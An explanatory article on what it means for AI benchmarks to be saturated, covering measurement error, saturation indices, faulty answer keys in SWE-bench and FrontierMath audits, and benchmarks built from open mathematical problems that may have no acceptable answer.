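# Benchmark saturation when the answers to the test problems are unknown

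## What does it mean for a benchmark to be saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that evaluators give to different AI systems under the same rules to compare them. Each problem, together with its wording and grading, is called an item. A system's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and regulators and customers use them to judge what the model can do.

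When MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems, appeared in 2021, the best models scored about 5%. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%, according to Skuse in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated and normally move on to a harder one. Since 2025, some of the harder ones have consisted of problems that nobody has solved. These benchmarks have no answer key, and some of their problems may have no answer, so nobody knows the highest possible score. People use "saturated" for three conditions, and a benchmark of unsolved problems can meet some of them without meeting the others.

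### Scores and measurement error

A benchmark score is an estimate of a system's underlying success rate. The same system would have scored a little higher or lower on a different hundred items of the same kind, and many systems also answer differently when given the same item twice. The resulting spread in scores, called measurement error, is usually expressed as the standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a share s of correct answers on n independent items. For a score of 90% on 100 items, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The score will fall within 3 points of the underlying success rate about two times in three, and within 6 points about nineteen times in twenty.

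Comparing two systems is harder, because both scores carry error. On a hundred items, the gap between two independent scores near 90% has a standard error of about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), so luck could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 8 points. If both systems take the same items, evaluators can compare them item by item and usually estimate the gap more precisely. Even so, scores of 94, 92 and 90 on a hundred items don't reliably rank three systems. A 2-point gap is frequently within the noise even on a few thousand items, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

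The margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, because the items are then fixed and only the system's own inconsistency causes error. Either reading can be reasonable for a list of open problems, meaning questions with no known solution. A mathematician who wants one famous conjecture settled does not think of it as a random draw from a pool, but someone forecasting the next year of AI mathematics probably should treat the listed problems that way.

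### Three meanings of the word

Statisticians tend to call a benchmark saturated when it has lost ranking power, meaning that the differences between the best systems have become smaller than the measurement error. In everyday use, "saturated" more often means that the top score is close to the maximum. Sometimes people mean exhaustion, where systems have solved every solvable item. An item is unsolvable if the benchmark's own rules would reject every possible submission. The number of solvable items is the reachable maximum, which may be lower than the total number of items.

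On an ordinary exam with a correct answer key, the three conditions are met at roughly the same time, so one word has been enough for all three. Suppose instead that a test has ten items and that items 9 and 10 are unsolvable, though its makers don't know this. The highest achievable score is 8. The two best systems available are A and B.

| Situation | A solves | B solves | Do the scores rank A and B? | Is the top score near 10? | Is anything solvable left? |
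|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tie | 1–4 | 1–4 | No | No | Yes, items 5–8 |
| One strong system | 1–8 | 1–2 | Yes | No | No |
| Split success | 1–4 | 5–8 | No | No | No |
| Late tie | 1–7 | 1–7 | No | No | Yes, item 8 |

In the early tie, an evaluator who looks only at rankings would declare the test finished with half of its solvable items still unsolved, although a better system could make the rankings informative again the next month. With one strong system, no solvable items remain, yet the test still clearly separates A from B (a gap of 60 points against a standard error of about 18). The makers, who believe that the maximum is 10, see 20 points of headroom and wait for a model to fill it, which no model can do.

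The split success is unusual because both systems score only 40%, which makes the test look hard and still useful, yet it is exhausted. This is visible only in the test's coverage, the share of items that any system has solved in any attempt, which is 80%.

The everyday meaning does not apply in any row, because no score can exceed 8. A test can also be saturated in the everyday sense and still rank systems. On a test of 10,000 items, scores of 99.0% and 99.3% are both near the top, but their difference has a standard error of only about 0.13 percentage points, so the order is fairly reliable. A test with no maximum score can also lose its ability to rank systems. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) describes a benchmark of mathematical bounds that systems keep improving, where each accepted improvement becomes the new record to beat. The paper concedes that the benchmark would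 still stagnate if no system could improve any record.

### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure saturation. It examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, drawn largely from the evaluation reports of major developers. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not approaching the ceiling, it calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model might end.

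To compute the index, they take the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and calculate the standard error of the difference between them, much as above, but with the square root of n in place of the number of items n. They divide the gap between the two scores by this standard error to get a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. They call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values from 0.9 upwards very high. An index of 0.7 or more requires a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

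Suppose the top model on a 100-item benchmark scores 90% and the fifth-ranked model scores 84%. The effective number of items is 10, the standard error of the difference is 15 points, R is 0.40, and the index is 0.85, which indicates high saturation.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The square root is there because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and without it the largest would have appeared to have almost no noise. Using it is a judgement call. With the textbook standard error, the example above drops from 0.85 to 0.20, which is low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried that setting on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them remained in the same band. A smaller standard error can only lower the index,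 so the count could not have risen above 29. The ranking therefore looks solid, but the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated depends partly on the chosen scale.

Some of the findings about causes are also weaker than their headlines:

- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks that keep their items secret were about as saturated as public ones. In their slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list this under "Myth Busting", which is a lot to hang on four private benchmarks against 56 public ones.
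- **Age.** The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to two years old and 0.60 for those older than five years. On its own this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that took all the recorded properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects.
- **Test size.** Larger tests were less saturated. This makes sense, since more items mean less noise, but the number of items is also an ingredient of the index. The same scores of 90% and 84% on 10,000 items instead of 100 give 0.20 instead of 0.85, before anyone has learned anything about the models.

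The second condition, the ceiling, is the difficult one for tests of unsolved problems. The index has no separate estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so five models tied at 5% and five models tied at 95% both get an index of 1. They acknowledge this and warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean that models have mastered the task. The index measures how far a benchmark has lost its ability to rank models, not whether models have exhausted it.

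### Fixed thresholds

A simpler approach is to call a benchmark saturated once a model scores above a chosen threshold. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) applied a threshold of 80% to 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. At least one model had passed it on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, so very few older benchmarks remained unsaturated. This method shows very clearly how fast benchmarks become saturated, and it requires only published scores.

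The choice of 80% is arbitrary, though, and others draw the line elsewhere. Skuse puts saturation at 90% or more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) also uses 80%, but requires more than half of the evaluated models to exceed it. SNIPS, a test of sorting smart-home requests into seven types, is saturated by that rule because 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. One of them scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly across the rest of the suite. Requiring a majority ties the rule more closely to whether a benchmark can still rank models. Under Deveci and Ataman's rule, a benchmark would be saturated if one model scored 81% and its nearest rival 60%, even though it would still clearly rank the two.

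Unsolvable items make a fixed threshold less reliable than the index. In the ten-item test above, a system reaches 80% only if it solves every solvable item. If a third item were unsolvable, no system could reach 80%, and the test would never count as saturated. Setting any fixed percentage requires an assumption about the maximum achievable score, which is a guess when the problems are open.

### Why evaluators turned to unsolved problems

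Hard problems with known answers were running out. Manrique and colleagues report that the best score on miniF2F, a set of olympiad problems in computer-checkable form, rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% four years later. Four systems have reportedly solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition. The maintainers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, consider its top tier saturated too. A few tests have lasted longer. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, says the graduate-level science test GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and was saturated in the winter of 2025, and he considers those two years a success.

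Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it no longer works to build benchmarks from text-only tasks with easily graded output that a human expert could do in several hours. One alternative it suggests is to pose tasks that people do not know how to do. FrontierMath: Open Problems takes this approach with a list of unsolved research problems, which grew to 50 in July 2026. For each problem, Epoch AI has a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution without needing a known solution to compare it with.

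A second reason is contamination. The answers to older benchmarks are often public, so they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. An open problem has no complete published solution to memorise, as far as the list's maintainers know.

Another complaint is that exam questions are artificial. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that test makers can make exams hard only by moving away from what people actually ask, while questions collected from real users tend to be easy and common. Real users' unanswered questions mostly avoid this problem, though a question can also go unanswered because it is dull or badly worded. UQ consists of 500 unanswered questions, filtered from about three million on the Stack Exchange websites. Model-based checks called validators weed out wrong answers before human experts review the rest.

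By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems, but nobody outside the companies knew how many others the same systems had tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark provides the denominator with a fixed list of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. A fixed list of solved problems, attempted on a fixed budget, would also provide a denominator. But open problems protect against contamination, and each success on them is a piece of new mathematics, so there is no need to extrapolate from exam performance to research.

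A benchmark made of unsolved problems has no answer key, so nobody knows its maximum score for certain. The problems also do not stay fresh. Manrique and colleagues point out that a system can be the first to solve a given problem only once, and after that the solution is public.

The usual terms for saturation fit the first results of FrontierMath Erdős badly. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, giving each one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Those scores give a saturation index of 0.78, which would make the benchmark highly saturated at release, with 66 items unsolved. "Stagnated", a term from the scheme of Akhtar and colleagues, fits better, but it presupposes that the ceiling is well above 3%, which nobody could have inferred from the scores in September. The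 evidence for a higher ceiling came from later solutions. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026).

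## How do faulty items hide the maximum when the answers are supposed to be known?

Ordinary benchmarks can have an unknown maximum too, for a duller reason: some of the answers in the key are wrong. A system that answers such an item correctly gets no credit for it. Suppose that a share e of the items has a wrong key, and that a perfect solver, who knows every true answer but has never seen the key, happens to match a wrong key with probability m. This solver gets all the sound items, which make up 1 − e of the test, and a fraction m of the faulty ones. The expected score is therefore

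1 − e + e·m

With e = 10% and m = 0, the test's honest maximum is 90%. The reachable maximum is still 100%, because the grader would mark answers copied from the key as correct on every item.

The value of m depends on the kind of fault. If the key lists 17 but the true answer is 19, a perfect solver never matches it, and m is 0. If the question is ambiguous and the key is based on one of two equally natural readings, m is about a half, and ten such items in a hundred lower the maximum only to 95%. Graders can also accept wrong answers, which raises the scores of imperfect solvers but doesn't affect a perfect one.

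If 10% of the keys are wrong, the honest maximum is 90%, and a system that scores 94% must have matched at least four in ten of the wrong keys. Luck or a popular misconception might explain that on a multiple-choice test, but it is much harder to explain when the answers are long integers or whole computer programs. Then either the system made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, it had seen the key (most likely in its training data), or the auditors overestimated the share of wrong keys.

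### How auditors choose the items they check

Measuring e takes expert time because the items have to be checked, so auditors often start with the items that good models get wrong. This finds faults efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. If a system scores s and never matches a wrong answer key, all the faulty items are among its failures and make up e/(1 − s) of them. With e at 10%, faulty items are a fifth of the failures at a score of 50%, a third at 70%, and all of them at 90%.

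OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a good example. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove unfair ones. By early 2026 the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

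OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required implementation details the description never mentioned. One task, for instance, accepts only programs that contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

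The engineers found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. They did not check the other 362, but those probably contain few tests that reject correct programs, since o3 passed them consistently. On that assumption, the honest maximum with m = 0 was about 84%, so the best models, at 80.9%, had roughly 3 points left to gain, not the 19 that a maximum of 100% would imply. If 59.4% were the error rate of the whole benchmark, the honest maximum would be about 41%, half of what models were already scoring.

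No total score had passed 84%, so the evidence of leaked answers came from individual tasks rather than the totals. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each time. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. A score can therefore include a good deal of memorised material and still be below the maximum achievable without leaked answers.

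Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, has a version of the same selection problem. Its makers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and models could answer three quarters of the rest. Out of 100 submissions, the filter would keep all 5 faulty questions and about 24 sound ones, so about 17% of the finished test would be faulty.

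Two reviews of the exam fit this pattern. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse compared the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature, and reported that the literature contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers ran their own expert review and found about 18% for this kind of question. Both reviews covered a whole subject area, not just the questions a model had failed, so neither figure has the bias of the SWE-bench Verified audit. The figures still differ widely, partly because experts disagree about what counts as wrong in a messy field, and they may not apply to the mathematics questions. If 18% did hold for the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. The best result in the score table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, so the most a model could gain by answering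 correctly would be about 17 points, instead of the 35 implied by a maximum of 100%.

### A score above the maximum

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). The filter relied partly on models' failed attempts, so it may have missed faults in tasks that models tend to pass. Still, this design comes much closer than the first audit's to giving an error rate for the whole test.

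The top score was 80.3%, but with 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks broken and m = 0, the honest maximum would be between 66% and 73%. Part of the excess is harmless, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a perfect solver would pass those anyway. The agents put these tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4%. Not counting them as broken raises the maximum to between 75% and 77%, still a few points below 80.3%.

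Leaked answers could explain that gap, but OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in its predecessor, and no model could recite a complete fix. It seems at least as likely that m is not zero. A test that requires a particular function name rejects many correct programs, but a programmer who follows the project's naming conventions will sometimes choose that name. If the model solved every sound task, it would need to pass only 15% to 20% of the overly strict or underspecified ones to reach 80.3%. A score above the calculated maximum is a good reason to look for leaks, but it proves a leak only if the auditors can show that m is close to zero, which is easier for a long numerical answer than for a computer program.

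### FrontierMath's error rate

The answers to FrontierMath problems are long numbers or similarly complicated mathematical objects. The problems were designed so that a solver who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. So m should be near zero for most wrong keys, and a perfect solver should lose nearly all the points for items with wrong keys.

Estimates of the error rate rose steeply. At the launch in November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 5% of problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but cautiously assumed 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. By the time the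 corrected version came out on 12 June, the figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

The first estimate was far too low even though it came from a random sample, which is the right way to avoid the bias described above. One reason may be what the reviewers counted. According to the *FrontierMath* article on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the second review covered 35 problems and found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. Two in 35 is close to 1 in 20, and counting the missing assumptions as well would give up to 23%. With so small a sample, the true rate of wrong answers could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 19%. But 42% is outside that range too, so the reviewers probably overlooked faults in problems they had read, which random sampling can't correct. Such faults are hard to spot because a typical problem takes a specialist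 hours or days to solve.

The errors change the meaning of an earlier result. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on the three lower tiers of the benchmark. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, and at least one run solved 57% of them (165 of 290). Epoch AI estimated that repeating the runs endlessly would raise this share to at most 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it allowed 10 points for faulty items and concluded that the other 20 were probably beyond the models of the day.

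The audit later corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed 5, together 43% of the original 300. That is as large as the share that no model had solved. The two groups surely did not coincide exactly, because models can still reach the expected answer to some faulty problems. Even so, the estimate that 20% of the problems were sound but too hard no longer has any support, because errors in the answer key could account for any or all of the apparent difficulty.

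### How Tier 4 reached its ceiling

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has the clearest ending of any of these tests. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically by spending some weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into one checkable answer. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the Chinese technology writer henry (2026) recounts that all models together had solved three problems, relying on correct but unjustified assumptions. At the time, Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

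OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI started an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In Tier 4 they corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. If a perfect solver would have missed all 19, the true maximum score on the old version was 62%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on that version. The model may therefore have had only 24 points of headroom, rather than the 62 implied by a maximum of 100%.

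Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. The formula predicts this if the faulty items block every system about equally. Claude Fable 5 led with 88% in June. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

That figure almost certainly means 40 problems out of 41. The full corrected version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published two of those 43 and normally scores models on the other 41. Forty out of 41 is 97.56%, whereas 42 out of 43 would round to 97.7%. Other scores in OpenAI's table also fit a total of 41. Claude Fable 5's 87.8% is 36 of 41, and Claude Opus 5's 73.2% is 30 of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is slightly off, since 34 of 41 is 82.9%, but someone may have rounded it to 83% first. OpenAI does not state the number of problems, so the 40 is inferred from the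 percentages.

By then, AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once. The last one solved was by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, who said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Astra solved that problem but, in its scored run, missed another that some system had solved before. Such variation between runs is normal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post on GPT-5 Pro reports two runs that each solved six problems and together solved eight, so each run solved two that the other missed. Single-run scores can therefore stay below 100% indefinitely because of small lapses, even on a test with no faulty items left. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, is the better guide to whether any problem is still out of reach, and for Tier 4 it is 100%.

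Full coverage shows only that systems have matched every answer key, and a system could match a wrong key if it had seen it. This is worth checking because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI checked GPT-5.4 Pro by comparing its results on those 28 problems with its results on the 20 that OpenAI could not see. A model that had learned the key should do better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI did not consider this difference statistically significant.

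The same reasoning helps interpret Astra's score. The audit removed seven problems, so if OpenAI's access has not changed, there are at least 13 problems among the remaining 41 that OpenAI has never seen. Astra missed only one of the 41, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. Access to the key can't explain that result, and few, if any, of the 13 keys are likely to be wrong. The tier is now both saturated in the everyday sense and exhausted, and it can no longer rank systems stronger than Astra.

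### What auditors can do with a known solution

The FrontierMath audit could establish all this because every problem came with a worked solution. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an auditor can compare the two derivations and look for the step where they differ. The models may be wrong, or the problem's author may have dropped a factor of two or relied on an assumption missing from the question. If the mistake is the author's, the auditor can repair the item and keep it. Across all four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and had to remove only 12.

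A problem's author is usually still available to answer questions about it, too. A critic in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public sample problem, on a conjecture about prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author replied, agreed about the formula and thanked the critic, but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far. Epoch AI corrected the page. Nobody had reported the mistake earlier, although this was the problem that outsiders were most likely to read.

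A problem can be faulty even when it has a worked solution. All 147 faulty problems in FrontierMath had one, and the benchmark had gone through peer review. In 2026, models seem to have become good enough for their disagreement with an answer key to count as evidence against it. OpenAI likewise says that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect now than a short time ago, because models can inspect tasks and tests in much more depth. As a result, audits are becoming routine. In October 2026, Epoch AI started a public series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

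When every system fails on a FrontierMath item, an auditor can use the known solution to find out whether the item is hard or broken. An open problem has no worked solution to compare with a failed attempt, and no author who knows the answer. The auditor can still check the wording and test the grading program for faults, but if every system fails, the problem may be hard, badly stated or impossible, and the failures look the same in all three cases.

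## Why might an open problem have no answer that a benchmark can accept?

Much of the evidence on impossible items comes from Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, where the task is usually to find a concrete mathematical object that a verifier can check. One item was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. The verifier only has to compare the 222,778 pairs of rows, which a computer can do quickly. Finding the grid is far harder, because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill one in.

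Working mathematicians propose the problems. Under Epoch AI's call for proposals, hosted on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, contributors are paid to write up the problem's history, word the prompt and supply test cases for the verifier. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, decides whether a problem is notable enough, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on already solved variants of the problems, then gives each model four attempts per problem.

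Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, but a program cannot check infinitely many cases. For these problems, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a set of numbers too large for brute-force search.

### Objects that do not exist

The verifier for a Hadamard matrix can confirm a correct grid, but if no such grid existed, it would reject every submission, including a correct proof that there is none. In this case a grid does exist. According to the benchmark's change log at Epoch AI, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution in August 2026, crediting three people and the company's model Claude. Until then, nobody knew for certain that the item was solvable.

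In his commentary for Epoch AI, Romik notes that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would suit the benchmark, while proving it would not. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one line. A single zero off the line would refute it, and a computer could confirm that zero. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, so there is no finite object for a verifier to test.

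Epoch AI left out the search for a zero that would disprove the hypothesis because mathematicians broadly agreed that there wasn't one. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, so no such zero exists. If the search had been on the list, every model would have failed it, and the failures would have been no evidence of the models' ability.

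A proof of non-existence can still settle a problem, but only outside the test. Epoch AI does not judge such proofs itself. If mathematicians accept one, Epoch AI will mark the problem as solved by AI if an AI system did most of the work, and remove the problem if humans did. A problem can therefore be unsolvable in this benchmark even though the mathematical question has an answer.

Epoch AI did keep some problems that may have no acceptable answer, especially important ones on which mathematicians have no firm consensus. Its example amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that the four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth structure (roughly, one consistent way of doing calculus on it). Using a method that Ciprian Manolescu and Lisa Piccirillo introduced in 2023, a model has to find two knots that are related in a particular way, one of which bounds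 a smooth disc in four-dimensional space while the other does not. If the conjecture is true, no such pair exists.

A submission can pass only if the conjecture is false and a pair of knots of this kind disproves it. The second knot must also have a non-zero value for at least one of five quantities that the verifier computes, because the verifier has no other way to recognise that the knot bounds no disc. The computation must finish within 30 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, most experts believe that the conjecture is false, but the method may yield no counterexample and complicated knots may take too much computation to check. If, for illustration, each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the probability that the item is solvable would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

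### Objects that are too large to check

The 30-minute limit matters because an object can exist that the verifier cannot check in that time. Epoch AI removed one item in September 2026 for this reason. It concerned Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are whole numbers that mathematicians use to break certain algebraic products into simpler pieces. Each coefficient depends on three partitions, which are lists of whole numbers in non-increasing order, such as 4, 2, 1. Multiplying every entry in the three lists by t turns the coefficient into a polynomial in t, such as t + 1. Ronald King, Christophe Tollu and Frédéric Toumazet conjectured that these polynomials never have a negative coefficient. The task was to find three partitions whose polynomial has one.

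The problem's contributor expected a counterexample to exist. Epoch AI's write-up, *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, argues that positivity is rare in combinatorics and that nothing seems to force it here. It attributes the lack of a known counterexample mainly to the difficulty of the computations once the partitions have more than about six entries, and suggests searching partitions with up to 20.

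Epoch AI's *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial* shows that the prompt allowed at most 7 entries in each partition, adding up to at most 30. About 1.6 billion triples of partitions fit those limits. The conjecture covers infinitely many cases, but a large enough computation could have checked every case the item allowed. If it had found no counterexample, the item would have been unsolvable and the conjecture would still have been open. Epoch AI removed the problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed, though it had not proved that there was none.

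### Verifiers that reject correct solutions

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two other problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". It did not say exactly what was wrong with either verifier, but the prompts suggest how a correct solution could have failed.

One problem was about del Pezzo surfaces, a basic family of shapes defined by polynomial equations, in a number system where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The known examples have at most seven singular points (places where the surface is not smooth), and the task was to produce one with at least eight. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* gives three recipes and requires the model to use one of them. A surface with eight singular points that fits none of the recipes would correctly answer the mathematical question, but the verifier could not accept it. Epoch AI reported in June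 that the verifier needed changes before it could handle the third recipe.

The other problem was to write an algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one. A knot has unknotting number one if it is really knotted but can be undone by passing the string through itself once, at the right place. According to Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One*, the verifier ran the algorithm on 300 knot diagrams and accepted it only if it classified all of them correctly within an hour, an average of 12 seconds per diagram. The verifier would have rejected a correct algorithm that took a minute per diagram, even though such an algorithm would have been a major result in topology.

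Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that can always determine if a knot has unknotting number one. In *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, Epoch AI considers either answer plausible, since mathematicians have found an algorithm for one closely related problem and proved that none exists for another. Even without a general algorithm, the benchmark item would be solvable, because some program gives the right answers for its 300 diagrams. Epoch AI conceded that a model might pass with a collection of ad hoc tricks. A benchmark item can therefore be solvable when the underlying problem is not, and vice versa.

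Testing a verifier on problems with known solutions does not catch all of these faults, because a new solution may take a form that the contributor has not thought of. Epoch AI removed all three problems because of problems with checking solutions, although the contributor of each was hopeful about the mathematics.

### How many items are unsolvable?

Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10% and "probably (hopefully) less than 40%" of the benchmark's problems are unsolvable. Of the 50 problems listed in July 2026, that would make 5 to 20 unsolvable and leave 30 to 45 that can be solved.

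The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem. For the 14-problem pilot version, Epoch AI aimed to include only problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, including within any limits on the size of the solution. Contributors who gave a figure between 50% and 80% were often very unsure of it.

If each of the 50 problems had an 80% chance of being solvable, the expected number of unsolvable ones would be 10. If the outcomes were also independent, the actual number would usually fall between 4 and 16, or 8% to 32%. Epoch AI's range is somewhat higher, which makes sense if some of the guesses fell below the target. The range could still be wrong if contributors tend to err in the same direction. Someone who spends weeks preparing a problem is probably inclined to believe it has a solution, and the size limits and verifiers have already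 caused trouble that contributors did not foresee. Too few of the problems have been settled to test the estimate, so it is best read as informed opinion.

Litt concludes in his commentary that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". He is right that the benchmark offers no general way to find out, though "never" may be too strong, since a solution or a proof that none exists can settle any single item. When it announced the pilot, Epoch AI replied that successes are meaningful whatever the other items turn out to be, and that failure on a whole group of problems is probably meaningful too. A simple calculation supports the second point for large groups. If ten items each have an independent 20% chance of being unsolvable, the chance that all ten are unsolvable is about one in ten million. A model that solves none of them has almost certainly missed a solvable item, though nobody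 can say which.

### Accepting disproofs as well as proofs

FrontierMath Erdős avoids some of these impossible items by letting a model prove either a conjecture or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom argue for this prove-or-disprove format largely because of one-sided checks, which accept an example of an object but not a proof that none exists. An item with such a check is unsolvable if the object does not exist, but if the item is restated as a conjecture that the object exists, a model can solve it by disproving the conjecture. The format also covers much more of mathematics, because most open problems call for a proof of a general statement and have no object to check.

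Erdős problem 74 is about infinite networks of points, some of them joined by lines. The points must be coloured so that no two joined points share a colour. Suppose that two colours are enough for every finite piece of a network once a few lines are deleted, and that the number of deletions may grow with the size of the piece, but only very slowly. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that, however slow the growth, some network of this kind would need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough. A benchmark that accepted only an example of such a network as an answer would have had an impossible item.

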